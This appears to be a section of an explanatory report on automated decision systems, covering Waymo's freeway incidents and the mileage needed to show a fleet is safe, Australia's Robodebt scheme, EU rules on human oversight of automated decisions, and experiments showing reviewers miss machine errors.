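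Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways in 2026. In June it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026)), and it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem. In November, after the cars had returned to freeways, three drove into another closed zone near San Francisco. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026)). Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and filed two more recalls (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)).

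The ban is consistent with Waymo's good safety record because the published comparison excludes freeways. Even a comparison that included them would not have shown the danger in the construction zones, because nobody was hurt there.

One federal investigation concerns a collision on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, whereas Cruise's car had set off for the kerb by itself.

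### How many miles would prove it?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has driven too little to draw a conclusion. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far is far enough. If a fleet's death rate is *r* per mile, the probability that it drives *m* miles without a death is

*P* = e^(−*rm*)

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, set *r* to the human rate and find the distance at which *P* falls to 0.05:

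*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r*

At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million. Waymo says its cars cover over 4 million miles a week, so they must have passed that total in early July. But the formula assumes no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, killing someone in another vehicle. Waymo's software was not to blame, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that a driver did nothing to cause, so a fair count has to include this one. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578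 million.

The distance required also depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles. But that average covers rural highways as well as city streets, and Waymo advises against using national figures. If the rate on Waymo's streets were half of 1.09, the fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

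Software updates undermine the mileage test, which assumes that the same driver covers every mile. Waymo's total combines many releases, so it is valid only if updates do not make the cars worse, and the August release, which had the school-bus fault, made them worse. But if the count restarted with each release, no release would drive enough miles to pass. The August release was in wide use for about seven weeks. At the 2 million miles a week that NPR gives for 2025, it drove some 14 million miles, a twentieth of what the test requires.

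Counting more common kinds of crash partly solves this problem. In 4 million miles, human drivers on Waymo's streets would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three. If a new software release drove as badly as people do, Waymo could probably tell within a week or two. Injury counts would not reveal a fault that has not hurt anyone yet, so the company also needs to look for near misses, which is how it found the school-bus fault.

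### Is better than human good enough?

Waymo cites modelling by RAND, the research institute where Kalra and Paddock worked. In that modelling, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271 million miles, and keeping a person at the wheel until the software is perfect would mean accepting injuries on that scale.

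That argument assumes that driverless miles replace human ones. At a crash rate 82 per cent lower, driverless cars would have to travel more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before they caused a net increase in crashes. Waymo miscalculates this threshold when it says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every driverless mile adds to the risk of a car crash.

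A good average safety record also doesn't excuse a particular fault. Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous near a school bus, and that danger can be corrected without losing the overall benefit. California's regulator treated the overall record and a particular fault separately in November 2026, when it withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways but let the cars stay on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

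## Automated debt notices: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme the press called Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from several hundred thousand people based on a calculation it had no legal right to use. A program compared the earnings welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient could not explain why, the program calculated a debt. The program had bugs, but it caused most of the harm while working as intended, because the rule for calculating debts was wrong.

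The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, traced how this happened. In its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### From a reason to look to proof of a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared recipients' declared income with the tax office's annual figures. Staff used mismatches to choose which files to open, and each year they reviewed about 20,000 of those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details of each payment. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

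Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The old method handled 20,000 a year and would have taken 43 years, so the designers removed the officer from most cases. The program sent the recipient a letter asking for an online explanation. If the recipient did not reply, failed to explain the mismatch, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, deduct money from current benefits, take the recipient's tax refund or use debt collectors.

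The scheme shifted the job of finding evidence from officials to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe money for fortnights up to five years in the past. The department's website had told recipients to keep their payslips for six months, and some of their employers had since closed. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

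### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a financial year, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without saying when she worked. The program divides this by the year's 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 a fortnight.

To see what follows, take a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

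| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While claiming (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings according to the program | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due according to the program | No claim | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the program calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, which the penalty raises to $6,435, but she owes nothing. The annual total and the arithmetic are correct, but the program has assigned half her wages to months when she earned none.

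Answering the letter might not have helped her. It listed the employer's name, the period and the total for her to confirm. She had earned $26,000 that year, so she might well have confirmed the details, and nothing warned her that the program would then average the total.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same wage every fortnight. Officers had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the wage was steady. But people on income support often have casual or seasonal work, which is why the law requires each fortnight to be assessed separately.

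Human Services knew before the scheme began how badly averaging performed. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Human Services could therefore hardly ever rely on the averaged amount. The figure counts differences of any size, in either direction, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of the people owed nothing.

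The system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even without these bugs, the woman in the example would have received a bill for $6,435.

### The number of people and the money

The department ran pilots and a manual version in 2015 and opened the online system fully in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, whereas its officers had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

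Sources differ on how many people were affected. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives more than 440,000, while Eureka Street reports that the scheme wrongly demanded money from 526,000. The refunds are better documented. The government repaid $746 million (all sums are in Australian dollars) to about 381,000 people. The refunds and the unpaid debts it cancelled came to $1.751 billion in total.

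The government also settled a class action. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a payment of $112 million, including legal costs, as interest for some of the group (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures*). The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to a notice from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services (*New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of $3,800 each (The New Daily, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026).

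The Independent puts the total at about $2.4 billion, which covers the refunds and cancelled debts as well as the two class action payments.

The worst harms were the deaths linked to the scheme. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves gave evidence to the commission. The commission also knew of a third death that appeared to follow a letter from the scheme, and it was confident there had been others.

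### Why nobody stopped it

People had plenty of time to intervene in Robodebt. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits legislation, advised that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, approved work on a proposal that noted the law would need to change. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet, officials had removed any mention of averaging and added a false assurance that the method of calculating payments would not change.

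The test suggested earlier for telling a bug from a wrong rule is to show the owner the instruction in plain language. Here the result therefore depends on who counts as the owner. The officials who designed the program would have recognised the rule as theirs, but most of Cabinet had approved something else.

Human Services first tried the scheme on small groups, a precaution Cloudflare had not taken with its configuration files. Such a trial is useful only if a bad result can stop the next stage. Two pilots in 2015 covered 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. A manager then decided not to send the head of the department a written briefing on the results. The commission could not tell whether the head learned of them some other way.

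By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. The responsible minister brought staff back into the process to carry out a manual step before any averaged calculation, but they applied the same formula, without the payslips that the old reviews would have obtained from employers. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in between 52 and 66 per cent of debts.

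The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into the scheme that year. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then produced it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The department also had a new internal opinion that it could average income "as a last resort", but the opinion cited no statute or case. The Ombudsman found in his April 2017 report that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted the report for the next two years.

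Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member held that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services disagreed with the reasoning but did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore. Instead the department corrected the debts that the tribunal set aside and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so people who appealed later had little chance of learning about them.

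In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging income was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, went to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. Human Services stopped relying on averaged income alone eight weeks later, and the court declared it insufficient in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

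That was 32 months after the tribunal's decision. Knight Capital's staff tried hard to stop its router, and did so in 45 minutes, because the errors were losing the firm money, whereas Robodebt's errors brought money in. The government had budgeted for savings of $1.7 billion over five years, and false debts looked the same as real ones in the accounts. The people who paid them were poor and scattered. Officials who raised doubts also had to disappoint ministers who had promised the savings, and the commission found a culture in which staff feared delivering bad news. A financial limit of the kind Knight needed would not have helped, because the accounts showed the scheme making a profit.

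### Michigan's fraud system

The American state of Michigan made a similar mistake at almost the same time, when it too treated an inference from averaged wages, plus a missing reply, as proof. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS decided without human review that thousands of people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. One of its methods spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so wages could appear in weeks when the person was out of work. It sent questionnaires, many to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings, it concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. That figure is not directly comparable with Australia's 95 per cent, which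 counts wrong amounts rather than wrongful accusations. Some of the people Michigan cleared of fraud may still have received too much.

### What survives of the case for automation

Benefit rules are well suited to computers. Given a person's true income for a fortnight, a program can calculate the payment instantly and apply the rules the same way to everyone, while two officers might apply them differently. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a committee report on automated decisions, notes that governments used such systems long before AI. Robodebt is not a reason to avoid automating that calculation once somebody has verified the earnings.

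Some overpayments were real. Irregular earnings seldom line up with the fortnights the department uses to calculate benefits, so honest people easily declare the wrong amount. A program can search hundreds of thousands of records for mismatches, which people could not do, and Human Services had successfully used one to choose files for review.

Consistency is a weaker argument for automated decisions than it sounds. Robodebt averaged each person's income in the same way, which was accurate for people with steady jobs but wrong for casual workers. If employers had reported wages by the fortnight, the same program could have treated both groups correctly.

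The department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries because the online system worked so badly. Eureka Street reports that the scheme cost the government $565.2 million. A lawful version would have avoided some of that cost, but it would also have had to ask employers for payslips when recipients did not reply. The designers had cut this work to make the savings possible. The commission thought that reviewing 20,000 files each year had probably already recovered most of the money, and that some of the remaining debts may have been too small to be worth collecting. It may have been sensible to take no action on many of the 866,857 mismatches.

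### New rules for automated decisions

In 2023, the commission recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government agreed in November 2023 to consider both (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It consulted the public for two months from November 2024 and published a summary in August 2025 (Attorney-General’s Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025)).

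In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead further work on a framework to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies (techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026)). At the same time it was seeking power, through a bill, to automate decisions in the national disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would cover decisions that ordinarily need human judgement and would make them harder to review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

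Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to make the commission's safeguards compulsory. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says the government has made no commitment to safeguards, which is a little harsh after the July announcement. But three years after the commission's report, Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions, whereas the European Union has restricted fully automated ones since 2018.

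Some narrower rules are in place. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, requires express legal authority before an automated system makes an administrative decision under an act. It also warns that such a system can make many inaccurate decisions in a short time. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their programs make and what personal information those programs use.

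That kind of disclosure would have done little to stop Robodebt, since newspapers had explained the averaging within months of the full launch and it continued for almost three more years. A requirement for legal authority addresses the problem more directly, but Social Services had already advised that the scheme needed new legislation, and officials kept this advice from Cabinet. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose rulings and articles had challenged averaging, assesses the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

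The commission's less prominent recommendations address those causes more directly. Proposals to Cabinet would have to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Departments would have three months to finalise a draft legal opinion or record why they had not. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions. Under those rules, the 2014 advice should have reached Cabinet, and other recipients could have read the tribunal's March 2017 decision.

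## Laws that require human oversight, and whether oversight works

Lawmakers who want to limit what machines may decide usually require a person to take part. In the European Union, the data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and the newer AI Act requires the makers of risky systems to design them so that people can supervise them. Both laws rely on the person who checks a machine's output to catch its mistakes. Experiments suggest that people miss many of these mistakes and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

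### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This would normally cover a loan refusal but not a film recommendation.

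The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to automate such a decision: the person expressly consents, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human step in.

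Taken literally, the word "solely" lets an organization avoid the article by having a clerk click "approve" on every line. European regulators said in 2018 that the clerk's involvement must be more than token, but for five years the EU's highest court issued no ruling that settled what that meant.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that uses personal data to estimate how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

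If SCHUFA had been right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA did not grant loans and the lender did not know SCHUFA's formula. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then has to comply with Article 22, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*.

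The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The test was how much the bank relied on the score, even though an employee may have signed every refusal. This is a better test than whether a person was present, but it is vague, because the ruling doesn't say how often a lender must follow the score for the ruling to apply. A bank that rejects six in ten low scorers after reading their files cannot be sure whether it does.

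### Moves to relax the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, the date of the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. An organisation may now leave most significant decisions to a machine, provided that it informs people, lets them respond, and has a person review the decision if they object. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The rules are still stricter for sensitive data, such as health records, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out.

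The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025. Its draft keeps the three exceptions but presents them as conditions under which automation is allowed. It also lets a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That could matter a good deal to a lender that employs loan officers, which would otherwise struggle to argue that automation is "necessary". Supporters in industry call the change a clarification. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, thinks the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the draft in much the same way.

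The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes on cookies, research and cyber incident reporting, but none on automated decisions. It adds that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

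### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 protects the people whom a decision affects. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. They must design each system so that the person overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
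- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each independently spots half of the false matches, together they spot three quarters. The gain is smaller if the second person knows the first has agreed.

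Article 14 is much more specific about oversight than Article 22. But a maker can comply with most of it by providing information and buttons, even if nobody uses them well. People who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that postponed them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

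### How common the assumption is

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone. When they cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

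Green also thinks that many of these policies contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. But if scores are allowed to change sentences, the court needed to know how accurate they were, and it could not learn that from a judge's discretion.

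### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *p* of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the outputs that were right. Review removes *p* × *c* errors per case and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*, so it reduces the total only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the error rate at which review begins to help:

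*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Take the invoice program again, with a clerk who approves each payment. The clerk catches half of the wrong payments and mistakenly rejects one in a hundred of the right ones, which sounds fairly competent. For every million payments:

| Program's error rate | Errors the clerk removes | Errors the clerk adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 9,990 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 9,000 |

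When the program's error rate is 0.1 per cent, the clerk adds about 20 errors for each one removed. The clerk adds as many errors as they remove when the program's error rate is just under 2 per cent. If every error counts the same, the clerk therefore does harm when the program is more accurate than that.

Missed errors and wrongful rejections usually differ in cost. At the 0.1 per cent rate, review still saves money, before counting the clerk's wages, if a missed error costs more than 20 times as much as a wrongful rejection. Suppose a wrong payment loses $2,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $30 in telephone calls and late fees. Per million payments, the clerk then saves $1 million and wastes about $300,000. That leaves 70 cents a payment for wages, enough for 84 seconds of the clerk's time at $30 an hour.

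The company would get far better results by showing the clerk only the doubtful payments. If all 1,000 errors were among 10,000 payments that the program flagged as uncertain, the same clerk would still catch 500 of them but would wrongly reject only 90 good payments. This depends on the program flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, whereas Cruise's car misread its collision and acted without a human check.

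### What the experiments found

Researchers have measured something close to *c* and *f* in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

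| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, with 12 of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. The machine was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. Only the most experienced group did better, by one percentage point.

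These figures overstate the problem in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions that no real AI product was involved, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. A rating one step off on the scale is not the same as a missed cancer. The figures also do not show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images without a suggestion.

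Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did make that comparison, using a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases unaided and again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers found a median of 71 per cent of these when working alone, but 39 per cent when using the AI, which had marked nothing suspicious.

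In the same experiment, the readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39 per cent against 21 per cent without it. This is odd, because copying the AI would have made them do worse. Perhaps they were more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain both changes. Every reader worked unaided first, so the order of the rounds could have played a part. Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI made the readers less watchful. They fixed their gaze on fewer spots per second in the cancers it had missed, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

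The research team suggests that AI vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But readers take longer when there are more alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on the image to 34 seconds with four or more.

Experience may protect people better than Dratsch and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent. For very experienced readers, the share did not change. But each group had only three people, so one unusually stubborn expert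 could account for much of the difference.

Doctors can still benefit from AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported a study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. An AI can improve average accuracy by helping on the cases it gets right, even if it hurts on the ones it gets wrong. But an oversight law is meant to protect people in the cases the AI gets wrong.

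### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision. The paper uses Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

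Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments, in which participants used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

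The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They drew on 420 papers and again found that combinations of people and AI beat people alone (by 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked just 30 papers at each stage. The two sets of papers hardly overlap, so the agreement with the earlier result is reassuring.

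Companies and governments often automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and human reviewers lowered accuracy in experiments where this was true. Those experiments measured average performance on tasks that researchers chose. A reviewer who makes the average slightly worse could still be worth having if she stops a rare disaster. The evidence on whether reviewers would notice such a disaster comes mainly from industry and medicine.

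### Why reviewers stop noticing

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators in process plants and aircraft, explains much of the difficulty. An operator who takes over only in emergencies gets out of practice, but emergencies require more skill than usual. The rest of the time, the operator watches a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. And if the owner installed the machine because it decides better than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge its decisions. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task", a description that Green quotes.

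For this reason, the arithmetic above, which treats *c* as fixed, overstates how well reviewers perform. As a machine improves, its reviewer sees fewer errors, expects fewer, and probably catches a smaller share of them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, which is hard to justify to an owner who automated to save money.

Frequent requests for confirmation can also lead operators to approve without checking. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that the machine often halted with a cryptic error message, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key. At one clinic it halted about 40 times on some days, almost always for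 harmless reasons.

In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the screen of a radiation therapy machine showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed P, as she had many times before, and the machine fired again. The first burst had already been a huge overdose, but she could not see or hear the patient because the video link was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

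The operator had the formal power to refuse, but pressing P to proceed had become a habit. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but it injured nobody because separate electrical interlocks shut off the beam. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

Sometimes the organisation gives the reviewer no chance to do the job. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a program to pick out claims that did not match its list of approved tests for each diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered only routine, low-cost tests and sped up payment, and that no patient went without care because the reviews came after treatment.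 That may be a fair defence of automating the refusals, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to make a medical judgement. Robodebt's staff had more time, but they applied the same formula as the program, so they could not catch its main error.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing ties Article 22 to human dignity, because it protects a person from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, someone who loses a benefit is entitled to a hearing from another person, even if the machine is usually right. The experiments do not test that argument. But such a hearing requires an official who listens and has the power to change the outcome, so anyone who accepts the argument should object to rubber-stamping at least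 as firmly as Green does.

Appeals also have an advantage over routine review, because people who have been wronged are more likely to complain. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. Half of the people it wronged complain, and so do 1 per cent of everyone else. The reviewer then receives 10,490 complaints, of which almost 5 per cent are justified. That is well above the break-even point for a reviewer as skilled as the clerk in the earlier example, who would correct 250 errors and make about 100 new ones.

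The other 750 errors go uncorrected, and 500 of them affect people who never complained. Green objects that a right of appeal puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but they are still worth having because they are where a reviewer's time does the most good.

He is more persuasive on accountability. Requiring a person to make the final decision is supposed to ensure that somebody is responsible for it, but the person held responsible is often the one with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which means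 only four in 100 matches would be right. If detectives threw out nine in ten of the false matches, about ten would remain, more than twice the number of true ones. Even after review had removed most of the errors, nobody should use a match as grounds for an arrest.

Green would therefore require the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve this case. This would be slow, and few decisions made entirely by people could meet the same standard. Agencies could reasonably reserve this process for decisions as serious as an arrest or the loss of an income.

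### Designing better oversight

Several changes to the reviewer's task look promising. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to record their own judgement before seeing its answer. This takes longer, since the person does the whole task, but it keeps them practised at it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation across studies, which other differences between the experiments might explain.

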